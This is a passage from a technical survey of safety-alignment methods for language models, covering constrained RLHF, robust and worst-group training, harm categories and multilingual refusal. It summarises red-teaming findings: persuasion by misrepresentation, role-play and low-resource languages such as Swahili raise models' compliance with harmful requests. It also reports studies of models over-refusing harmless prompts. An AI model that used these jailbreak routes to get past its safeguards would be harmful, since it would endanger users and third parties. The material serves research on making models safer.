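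The relaxed constraint permits what *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls safety compensation. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, which satisfies the constraint even though the second response is unsafe. Because $\lambda$ falls when the average is below zero, training then focuses on helpfulness and does little to make the second response safer.

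Measuring the average more carefully does not ensure that every response is safe. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) accept a trained model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, computed on held-out data, is low enough. If half of 1,000 held-out responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of +5, the one-sided 95 percent bound is about −2.1. With a threshold of zero, the model passes even though half of its responses are unsafe.

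### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, so a very safe response can no longer offset an unsafe one. In the example, the two costs become 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5 instead of −2.5.

Requiring the average of $\max(C,0)$ to be zero is equivalent to constraining every response. The quantity is never negative, and an average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if all of them are zero. RePO therefore solves

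$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Bigl\{-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(C(x,y),0)]\Bigr\},$$

plus a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. If any response has a positive cost, the inner maximum is infinite, because $\lambda$ can grow without limit. Only models with no violations have a finite value, and the best of these is the most helpful one.

In practice the equivalence is only approximate. A language model gives almost every string some small probability, so the average violation never reaches zero. Peng and colleagues let $\lambda$ rise but never fall, and capped it at 15 for one model and 80 for the other. With a cap, a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small violation.

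RePO also differs from worst-group training over single prompts, which would put all the weight on the prompt with the highest cost. If one prompt in 100 has a cost of 5 and the rest are safe, the average violation is 0.05, the same as if every prompt had a cost of 0.05. But the highest cost is 5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The two objectives are certain to agree only when there are no violations.

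At each step, the model responds to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm divides the responses according to whether their cost is above zero. For safe responses, the update increases helpfulness and ignores cost. For unsafe responses, it uses

$$\frac{L_R-\lambda L_C}{1+\lambda},$$

where $L_R$ and $L_C$ are the training objectives for reward and cost. At $\lambda=1$ the two have equal weight, and at $\lambda=15$ the cost objective has 15/16 of the weight. Safe RLHF applies one multiplier to the whole batch, so a model can also gain by making an already safe response more cautious. RePO gives no credit for that.

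### What the tests found

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small open models, on prompts from the Safe RLHF project. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which uses direct preference optimization for helpfulness and safety in turn. The first three measures in the table come from the reward and cost models that guided RePO's training. The last comes from GPT-4o, which judged responses to 518 prompts, 100 from the Safe RLHF project's test set and the rest from four other datasets.

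| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
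| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost well below zero, yet the cost model rated 23 percent of its responses unsafe. RePO reduced this to 8.5 percent without lowering the helpfulness score.

In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues followed the training of Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts, chosen so that the model's average cost started above, near or below zero. On the set where it started below zero, almost half of the responses were unsafe at first. In the last steps of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, but only a few were under RePO.

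The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Peng and colleagues used Dai and colleagues' released Safe RLHF model for Alpaca-7B. They ran both methods themselves for Llama-3.2-3B, but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. They did not report how often the models refused harmless prompts, so the helpfulness score is the only check on over-refusal.

### Errors in the cost model

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) reject a constraint on every response. They argue that it would require a worst-case limit over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". Their method, CS-RLHF, penalizes $\max(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0)$, where $d$ is the permitted average cost. This formula averages costs before removing negative values, whereas RePO's removes negative values first. With costs of −10 and +5 and $d=0$, the penalty is zero under CS-RLHF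 and 2.5 under RePO.

The criticism of brittleness applies to a method that trains only on the worst response, because that response may change at every step. It applies less to RePO, which averages the violations in a batch. CS-RLHF also limits how much safe responses can offset unsafe ones, because its cost model gives scores between 0 and 1. No response can then have a large negative cost, and if the average cost is at most $d$, at most a share $2d$ of the responses can have a cost above 0.5. All of those responses could still be in one language.

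A more serious problem for RePO is that cost models make mistakes. Pandit and colleagues give examples of safe responses that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe. In one, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggested calling a locksmith. Another response refused to help someone obtain sensitive information from government databases, and called social engineering dangerous and unethical. They attribute the high scores to words such as "dangerous", which the cost model penalizes regardless of context.

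They also trace some errors to how the cost model learns. Five responses to a prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels. If all five responses are safe, the comparisons still push up the cost of the least safe one, and can push that cost above zero.

RePO would put a refusal wrongly scored as unsafe in the unsafe part of the batch and train the model away from it, more strongly as $\lambda$ grows. Safe RLHF would also penalize the refusal, but once the average cost is below zero, $\lambda$ shrinks and the error matters less. Scoring unsafe responses as safe matters just as much. A cost model that Peng and colleagues trained on the same kind of data correctly classified 86 percent of test responses as safe or unsafe. With a cost model that is wrong that often, a language model can still give many unsafe responses even if none scores above zero.

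### Mislabeled examples

Mislabeled training examples also tend to have high losses. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) studied how this affects two methods that give extra weight to high losses without using groups. One minimizes CVaR, the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest losses, and the other is Hashimoto and colleagues' method.

On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, both methods were less accurate than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training examples, and both methods became accurate and stable. When they randomly flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, average-loss training got only slightly worse, but the accuracy of the other two methods fell sharply and became unstable again.

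Their remedy, DORO, discards the small share of examples with the highest losses in each batch and then applies the worst-case objective to the rest. They tested it on CivilComments, a collection of about 269,000 online comments for training toxicity classifiers. The table gives accuracy with 95 percent confidence intervals, and the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups.

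| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 92.0 ± 0.2% | 64.6 ± 2.5% |
| CVaR | 89.1 ± 0.8% | 63.9 ± 4.4% |
| CVaR with DORO | 90.5 ± 0.7% | 68.0 ± 2.1% |

CVaR alone lowered average accuracy and did not help the worst group. DORO did better, but its interval for the worst group overlaps with that of average-loss training.

For refusals, discarding the highest losses could remove the failures a developer is looking for. In the invented example of 10,000 prompts, the worst 1 percent is 100 prompts, which could include all 60 failures in Swahili. The loss alone does not distinguish a mislabeled prompt from one in a neglected language. Averaging within groups reduces the effect of a wrong label. One wrong label in a group of 100 prompts changes the group's failure rate by at most one percentage point, but a mislabeled prompt in its own group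 can have a failure rate of 100 percent and receive all the weight.

### When the worst case reduces to the average

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic limitation of methods that minimize the worst loss over all reweightings of individual examples within a fixed distance of the original data. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, a model with fewer errors overall also has a lower worst-case loss, unless the worst-case loss has already reached 1. Minimizing the worst case therefore selects the same model as minimizing the average.

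This is because all errors have the same loss. The worst reweighting moves as much weight as it can from correct answers to errors, so the result depends only on the number of errors. The original model from the invented example therefore gets the same result as a model with the same number of failures spread almost evenly over the languages.

| | English failures (of 9,000) | French failures (of 900) | Swahili failures (of 100) | CVaR, worst 5% | Worst-group loss |
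|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 27 | 60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Even failures | 159 | 16 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

Both models fail on 177 prompts, so every measure that treats the prompts as interchangeable gives them the same score, and only the worst-group loss differs between them.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that varies from one error to another. Hu and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, worst-case training can still lead to the classifier that is best on average. For two-class problems with finite data, they showed that a solution of worst-case training also solves average-loss training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss gives outliers more influence, which is consistent with what Zhai and colleagues observed.

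The equivalence does not hold if developers use the same severity-based cost for training and evaluation. A response with a cost of 20 then counts for more than one with a cost of 1, so two models with the same number of unsafe responses can have different worst cases. The equivalence holds again if developers use the refusal rate for the final evaluation.

### Controlling the tail of the cost distribution

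Some newer methods therefore keep a graded cost and limit its upper tail, without requiring every response to be safe. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of the responses do not exceed, so that only 5 percent of responses cost more than $Q(0.95)$. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance or RAD, aims for a model whose cost is no higher than the reference model's at any $q$. This relation between two distributions is known as first-order stochastic dominance. The constraint used in training is

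$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\bigl(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\bigr)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required improvement and the weights $w(q)$ express which parts of the distribution matter. Equal weights correspond to the average cost, and weights on the highest costs alone correspond to CVaR.

The constraint counts decreases in cost but not increases, so with equal weights a new model can satisfy it by lowering some costs while raising others. Suppose the reference model has costs of −5 and 4, and the new model has costs of −30 and 6. The improvement is 25 over half of the distribution, or 12.5 in total, which satisfies a requirement of 10 even though the worse response became more harmful. With weights only on the upper half, the measured improvement is zero and the new model fails. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires that the cost does not rise at any $q$.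 They report that such increases typically shrink toward zero by the end of training.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several choices of weights and three random seeds. They used the cost model from training to measure the share of safe responses, which was 55 percent before safety training. GPT-4o-mini then compared each version's responses with those of Safe RLHF and chose the less harmful one. The prompts for this comparison came from HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful prompts not used in training.

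| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench: win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 ± 5% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8% |
| RAD, one quantile | 88 ± 10% | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97 ± 0% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96 ± 1% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9% |

The improvement over Safe RLHF came from emphasizing the highest costs, not from comparing whole distributions, since the version with equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF. With CVaR weights, the average cost was higher than under Safe RLHF, but costs in the tail were lower and more responses were safe. The reward model rated the CVaR version less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the version with exponential weights about as helpful. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead was smaller than the variation between seeds.

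A developer who uses CVaR must also choose the fraction $\alpha$ of responses that counts as the tail. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a hospital could select a stricter setting than a creative-writing service. A small network converts $\alpha$ into weights for several sets of attention parameters, which adds about 1 percent to the model's size. They trained the model on five values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it on the values in between.

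The main experiments used the model Pythia-70M. The score was the negative of the harm cost, averaged over the worst share $\alpha$ of responses, so higher is better. At $\alpha=0.2$, the adjustable model scored 8.54, a model trained only for $\alpha=0.2$ scored 8.58, and one trained at $\alpha=0.9$ scored 5.57. At $\alpha=0.8$, the adjustable model scored 9.19 and a model trained only for that level scored 9.21.

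However, a single model trained at the strictest setting, 0.1, did almost as well, scoring within 0.06 of the adjustable model at all four test levels. Any benefit from adjusting $\alpha$ would have to be in helpfulness or variety, which this score does not measure.

Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. This protects against an occasional bad response to an ordinary prompt, but good results on some prompts can still offset bad results on others. A model that consistently gave harmful answers in Swahili could do well on this measure if Swahili prompts were rare. RAD pools the harm scores from all prompts before it measures the tail, so it would give those answers extra weight if they were among the most harmful.

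### What named groups add

Hu and colleagues proposed reweighting whole groups chosen by the user, as group DRO does, so that the worst reweighting cannot target individual errors. In one test, they merged the topics of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, into seven classes and kept the original topics as groups. Under the worst reweighting of the topics, the error rate was 35.6 percent for average-loss training, 37.8 percent for weights on single examples and 31.1 percent for weights on groups. Group weights raised ordinary error from 19.0 to 23.3 percent. The pattern was the same on the three other datasets where they used subcategories as groups.

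CVaR bounds the loss of any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, even one that nobody has named, but the bound can be loose for small groups. To cover Swahili in the invented example, $\alpha$ must be 0.01, so the tail consists of 100 prompts. Both models compared above fail on more than 100 prompts, so CVaR is 1 for both. This bound is correct, but it is the same for the model that fails on 60 percent of Swahili prompts and the one that fails on 2 percent.

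Small values of $\alpha$ also make training harder. On the CelebA photographs, where the smallest group was about 0.8 percent of the data, Zhai and colleagues got the best worst-group accuracy with DORO when $\alpha$ was 0.25, which is too large for the bound to cover that group. They also used group labels in the validation data to select their models, and found no satisfactory way to select them without labels. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR, for example, worked poorly.

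Tracking named groups can also expose failures that the cost model measures poorly. After RePO training, GPT-4o judged 94 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses safe on the sample from the Safe RLHF project's test set, but only 49 percent on PhysicalSafety, a set of 100 prompts about everyday physical dangers. One such prompt asked for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. Peng and colleagues did not use their cost model on this dataset because they thought it might be inaccurate there. If the cost model gives unsafe responses a low score, they will not appear in the tail at any value of $\alpha$. A developer who tracks physical safety as a separate group, with a judge suited to it, can still find them.

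Finally, a constraint on every training prompt does not directly cover new prompts, because each group contains only one training prompt. A broader group, such as all requests in Swahili, also includes new prompts, so its failure rate on fresh prompts is a reasonable estimate for similar requests.

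## Dividing by harm category

Safety policies usually list prohibited subjects, such as fraud, self-harm and hate speech, so harm categories are an obvious choice of groups. Developers can label each prompt before training starts, and the people who wrote the policy can interpret the results. But the category with the most failures is often not the one where failures do the most damage, and a worst-group objective counts all failures equally unless the developer weights them by severity.

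### Refusals across 44 categories

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into a common list of categories and found very uneven coverage. Fraud, explicit sexual content and social stereotypes each had nearly three times as many prompts as self-harm. An average over these prompts therefore gives self-harm about a third of the weight of fraud.

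To build a balanced benchmark, Xie and colleagues merged the earlier taxonomies and split broad categories such as "illegal activities" into narrower ones. GPT-4 assigned existing prompts to the new categories. Four of the researchers read the prompts that fit nowhere and revised the list until they agreed it needed no further changes. The result has 44 categories with ten prompts each, or 440 in total, all phrased as direct instructions. Rewording each prompt in 20 ways, including as questions, slang, role-play, persuasion, ciphers and translations, adds another 8,800.

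The benchmark's score is the fulfillment rate, the share of responses that give substantial help with the request. A response that opens with an apology and then helps counts as fulfillment. A small language model fine-tuned on human labels classified the responses. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

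Xie and colleagues tested 56 models without training any of them. The models are now obsolete, but the differences between categories are still instructive. On average, the models fulfilled only 9 to 11 percent of requests involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, but 50 percent or more in eight of the 44 categories. Most models readily gave legal advice, and only Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every request for it.

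Some of this variation reflects policy. GPT-4o, which fulfilled 30 percent of the 440 requests, refused all ten requests for explicit sexual content but answered most requests for advice on adult topics. Xie and colleagues point out that this matches OpenAI's published rules of May 2024, which allowed discussion of adult topics but not erotica. In 41 of the 44 categories, at least one model refused all ten prompts, so safety training at the time could get a model to refuse such requests in nearly all the categories.

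A developer who applied group DRO to all 44 categories, with refusal as the target in each, would therefore have put much of the weight on subjects such as legal advice and trained the model to refuse requests that many developers want it to answer. Xie and colleagues intended users of the benchmark to disregard categories that they consider permissible. Choosing which categories to disregard matters more for worst-group training than for training on the average loss, because a single unsuitable category can receive most of the weight.

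### Categories that the judge handles badly

Worst-group training also needs a way to measure failures in each category. Developers often use a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, including platform rules, laws and professional guidelines. It sorted the rules into more than 400 risk categories. Language models with weak or no safety training wrote examples that broke each rule, and Kang and colleagues generated safe counterparts on the same subjects. The dataset has more than 100,000 examples.

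The main score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe examples that the guard flags. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across the guard models was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Half the examples are safe, so a guard that flagged everything would score 0.667.

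Average precision on social media was about 0.70. At that precision, an F1 of 0.715 corresponds to a recall of 73 percent, and an F1 of 0.273 to a recall of only 17 percent. This gap could reverse the order of the group losses. Suppose a language model gives unsafe responses to 15 percent of harmful prompts about hate speech and 40 percent of those about identity misrepresentation. Ignoring false alarms, a guard with these recall rates would flag unsafe responses to 11 percent of the hate speech prompts and 7 percent of the identity misrepresentation prompts. Group DRO would then give more weight to hate speech, although the model fails much more often on identity misrepresentation.

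The low scores may arise partly because guard developers train their models on their own lists of categories, which may not include identity misrepresentation. Kang and colleagues criticize such lists as ad hoc, although their own sources are mostly Western institutions and global platforms.

An average can also rise while performance on one category falls. Across 23 categories of Instagram's rules, the average F1 of Meta's LlamaGuard rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. Its F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but its F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth, and its F1 on platform abuse was still at 0.440.

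### What developers publish for current models

Published results for recent models only partly show the differences between harm categories. The overall harmlessness score for Claude Fable 5.1 pools 16 policy areas. Some categories have separate tests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 added multi-turn conversations about election integrity, in which the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Claude Opus 4.8. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, covers biological threats and cybersecurity separately from general harmlessness, according to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's published refusal rate for Astra covers only cyber jailbreaks.

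These tests use different kinds of prompts and different measures of failure, so we cannot find a model's worst category by looking for the lowest published score. For example, a 5 percent failure rate on direct questions is not equivalent to a 5 percent failure rate under jailbreak attacks. Finding the worst category would require one set of prompts, equally adversarial in every category, and a judge with similar accuracy in each.

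### One reward model for each category

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2025) uses harm categories in training itself. Its method, DR-IRL, divides harmful prompts into seven categories: insults, discrimination, crime, bodily harm, mental health, privacy and property, and unethical conduct.

They began with 1,000 harmful prompts per category so that common categories would not dominate. For each prompt, a language model wrote a demonstration with a few reasoning steps of at most five words each, followed by a refusal. The demonstrations varied in quality. For the claim that rural children are less smart than city children, the model wrote one that gave a "language barrier" as the reason for refusing.

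The next step was to train a reward model for each category by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of good behavior. For a prompt $x$ with demonstration $y$, the current language model produces its own response $\tilde y$. Training then moves the parameters $\phi$ of the reward model $r_j$ for category $j$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\phi\bigl[r_j(x,y)-r_j(x,\tilde y)\bigr],$$

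where $\beta$ is a constant. This raises the score of the demonstration relative to that of the model's own response. The algorithm then updates the language model to favor responses with high rewards and repeats the comparison. At the end, Cheng and colleagues keep only the seven reward models.

The reward models scored the demonstration above a language model's reply between 89.6 percent of the time, for privacy and property, and 92.4 percent, for insult. A reward model from OpenAI did so 78.9 to 83.1 percent of the time on the same categories. The test used 1,000 prompts per category, the same number as in the training set, so some or all of them may have been training prompts.

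Finally, Cheng and colleagues trained the language model with Group Relative Policy Optimization. The "group" in this name is a set of responses to one prompt, not a subset of the data. The model generates several responses, the reward model for the prompt's category scores them, and each response $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i=\alpha\,\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and $\alpha=1$, the best has an advantage of 1.60 and the worst −1.07. Lowering all four rewards by ten points would not change the advantages.

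The factor $\alpha$ scales the update by difficulty and is the product of two terms. For the first, Cheng and colleagues split the demonstration and the model's response into short sentences and use a text encoder to measure how similar they are. The difference $\delta$ is 1 minus the average similarity, and the term is

$$\alpha^D=\frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta_j)},$$

where $\bar\delta_j$ is the mean difference in the category and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The second term, $\alpha^M$, uses the gap in reward between demonstrations and responses. It divides $\sigma$ of the category's average gap without outliers by $\sigma$ of the average gap with them.

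The paper is inconsistent about whether a larger $\alpha^D$ indicates an easier or a harder prompt. In the formula, $\alpha^D$ grows as the response departs from the demonstration, so a prompt that the model answers would usually get more weight than one it refuses. But $\sigma(\delta)$ rises only from 0.50 to 0.73 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so the highest weight in a category is less than 1.5 times the lowest.

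Neither term compares one category with another. If every response in one category had a difference of 0.8 and every response in another had 0.1, $\alpha^D$ would be 1 for every prompt in both. The second term is close to 1 unless outliers distort the category's average. DR-IRL does not minimize a worst-group loss and has no mechanism for giving more weight to the category with the most failures.

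### What the seven reward models added

Cheng and colleagues compared seven reward models with a single one on Llama-3.1-8B. StrongREJECT scores responses to harmful requests, here under two jailbreak methods. The WildChat and stereotype figures are refusal rates, the first on highly toxic prompts from real conversations and the second on prompts that promote stereotypes.

| Reward models | StrongREJECT | WildChat | Stereotypes | GPU-hours |
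|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9182 | 71.48% | 96.25% | about 100 |
| Seven | 0.9361 | 74.21% | 98.87% | about 120 |

The seven reward models used 20 percent more compute and added 1.79 points on StrongREJECT, 2.73 on WildChat and 2.62 on stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to avoiding the interference that arises when one model has to score every kind of harm. Extra capacity could also explain them, since seven reward models have about seven times as many parameters as one. The comparison includes no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to know how much of a two-point gain would recur if the experiment were repeated.

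It also does not show whether the weakest category improved. Cheng and colleagues plot refusal rates in all seven categories for DR-IRL and four other methods, and report that DR-IRL had the highest rate in each. They do not single out the worst category. The plot compares complete training methods, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing the reward model.

Difficulty scaling appeared to matter more. With seven reward models but no scaling, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.892 on StrongREJECT, and 0.936 with the full method. For Qwen-2-7B, scaling raised the score from 0.596 to 0.880, a surprisingly large gain from a factor that mostly adjusts weights within categories.

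Cheng and colleagues do not report how often the model refuses harmless prompts, even though every demonstration is a refusal. One of the supposedly harmful prompts says that men, like women, often face unfair treatment in society. A model that learned to refuse such statements would do well on these safety tests but poorly in ordinary conversation.

A developer could turn DR-IRL into a worst-group method by keeping a weight for each category and raising it when the model does badly on that category. The separate reward models would make this harder, because their scores are not on a common scale. Adding ten points to every reward in one category changes neither the difference used to train the reward model nor the advantages used to train the language model. An average reward of 2 for privacy and 3 for insult therefore does not show that the model handles privacy worse. The developer would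 have to base the weights on a measure that is comparable across categories, such as failure rates from a single judge.

### Weighting categories by severity

Comparable failure rates still count an insult and instructions for abusing a child as one failure each. A developer can correct this by giving each category a severity $s_g$ and minimizing

$$\max_g\ s_g L_g(\theta).$$

The guarantee of ordinary worst-group training carries over. If users send prompts from the categories in proportions $q_g$, then

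$$\sum_g q_g\,s_g L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g\ s_g L_g(\theta),$$

so the maximum bounds the average severity-weighted harm for any mix of requests. The following invented figures show how much the weights can change.

| Category | Failure rate | Severity | Weighted loss | Highest rate allowed by a limit of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Fraud | 8% | 5 | 0.40 | 4% |
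| Child exploitation | 1% | 100 | 1.00 | 0.2% |

Severity weights would make group DRO concentrate on child exploitation instead of insults. Without them, the failure rate for child exploitation could rise from 1 to 19 percent and the worst-group loss would not change.

This problem is likely to arise in practice, because models often do better in the more serious categories. In Xie and colleagues' tests, models refused requests about child-related and sexual crimes more often than requests in most other categories. Kang and colleagues also attacked guard models with adversarial text, using categories based on the European Union's AI Act. The attacks succeeded less often for practices that the law prohibits than for those it regulates less strictly, and almost never succeeded in the prohibited categories against the guard model WildGuard. An unweighted worst-group objective would therefore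 tend to move effort from grave harms to milder ones.

The weights are a policy decision, and experiments cannot settle whether child exploitation should count 100 or 1,000 times as much as an insult. Some developers may find it easier to set a tolerable failure rate $t_g$ for each category and minimize the largest excess over that rate, $\max_g\,(L_g-t_g)$. If some failures in a category are unavoidable, perhaps because human judges disagree about the right response, a suitable tolerance also keeps the category from drawing training weight indefinitely.

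Developers can also respond to severity outside training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The additional safeguards cover two fields where misuse could be especially damaging, whether or not the model fails most often there.

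Severity also varies within a category. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a reward model to account for these differences. The model takes a conversation and a written description of each prohibited category, and outputs a label and a score between 0 and 1. They created the training data with a language model, which listed subcategories, such as severed body parts under violence, and ranked them by severity. It then wrote stricter versions of the category's description, which prohibit more of the subcategories, and more lenient versions, which prohibit fewer. The reward model learned to give the same conversation different scores under the stricter and more lenient versions.

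A classifier sometimes flagged more conversations under the generated description meant to be more lenient than under the stricter one. Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if they were statistically confident that the stricter version caught more than 95 percent of the conversations caught by the lenient one. When they inspected 100 of the remaining pairs by hand, 85 had the intended order.

### Disagreements over categories

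Categories are also easier to change when the reward model reads them as text. DR-IRL needs new demonstrations and another reward model for each new category. Jiang and colleagues' model needs only a new description, although its performance on unfamiliar rules varies. Its F1 was 94.6 percent on one benchmark of configurable safety rules and 75.8 percent on another.

Developers have reason to want this flexibility because taxonomies differ widely. Cheng and colleagues use seven categories, Dai and colleagues 14, Anthropic's evaluation 16 and Xie and colleagues 44. Legal definitions also differ. Xie and colleagues note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany, while the First Amendment often protects it in the United States. A low worst-category loss under one taxonomy is therefore weak evidence of a low one under another, especially if the first has broad categories. For example, DR-IRL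 treats "Crimes and illegal activities" as a single group, so a good average for crime could hide frequent failures on fraud.

Even with an agreed list, many prompts fit more than one category. Cheng and colleagues put a request about stealing credit card details online under crimes and illegal activities, but it could also belong to privacy and property. This choice determines which reward model scores the response in DR-IRL, and in group DRO it would determine which category's loss rises if the model complies. If labelers choose inconsistently, differences between categories may partly reflect who labeled the prompts.

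A single harm category can also include opposite failures: unsafe responses to toxic prompts and refusals of harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models on prompts about different demographic groups, most of which a harm taxonomy would place under hate speech or discrimination. Airavata-7B responded unsafely to 8.99 percent of toxic prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model. Llama-3.1-8B responded unsafely to at most 0.20 percent of toxic prompts about the groups they highlight, but it refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52 percent of those that mentioned Latinos. Giving harmful hate-speech prompts more weight in training might help Airavata-7B, but it would probably make Llama-3.1-8B refuse even more harmless prompts.

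### Phrasings that affect every category

Harm categories are least useful when a model fails because of how a request is phrased. Xie and colleagues tested eight models on reworded prompts and found that technical vocabulary raised every model's fulfillment rate, by 8 to 19 points. Role-play raised it by 30 points for Mistral-7B but lowered it by 4 for Llama-3-8B. Ciphers usually lowered the rate, because the models could not decode the request and replied with nonsense, which counted as refusal.

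Persuasion had the largest effect. When the prompt used misrepresentation, a persuasion technique that gives a false picture of the person or the situation, the fulfillment rate rose from 30 to 95 percent for GPT-4o and from 22 to 51 percent for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o then refused about 22 of the 440 prompts. Each of the 44 categories has ten prompts, so GPT-4o refused every prompt in at most two categories.

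Group DRO by harm category would not correct such a failure. If a phrasing adds the same amount $c$ to the loss of every category, the multiplier for category $g$ becomes

$$\exp\bigl(\eta(L_g+c)\bigr)=\exp(\eta c)\,\exp(\eta L_g).$$

The factor $\exp(\eta c)$ is the same for every category, so it cancels when the algorithm divides the weights by their sum, and the weights are the same as they would be without the persuasive phrasing. If only a few training prompts use that phrasing, they keep their small share of each category, and training does little to correct the failure.

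Grouping the prompts by phrasing would give the persuasive ones their own weight. A developer who also wanted to protect individual harm categories could use a group for each combination of category and phrasing, but 44 categories and 20 rewordings would make 880 groups, with only ten prompts in each.

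## Dividing by language

Software can detect the language of most prompts, so language groups are easy to create. Refusal rates also often differ greatly between languages. But developers may have little or no training data in the languages where a model does worst. A high measured failure rate may mean either that the model gives dangerous help in that language or that it can't write the language at all.

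### Training on four languages and testing on ten

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested the models in those languages and in Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. One test was MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o labeled each response safe, unsafe or invalid. The attack success rate here counts both unsafe and invalid responses.

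Supervised fine-tuning on refusals lowered Qwen-3-8B's average attack success rate across ten languages from 21.7 to 17.1 percent. But the rate rose from 94.9 to 96.2 percent in Swahili and from 19.7 to 35.9 percent in Javanese. The average over the other eight languages fell from 12.8 to 4.8 percent.

The absence of Swahili and Javanese from the training data cannot fully explain their results, because Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai were also missing and the rate fell by more than half in all four. Models see much more text in those four languages during pretraining, which may help refusals carry over.

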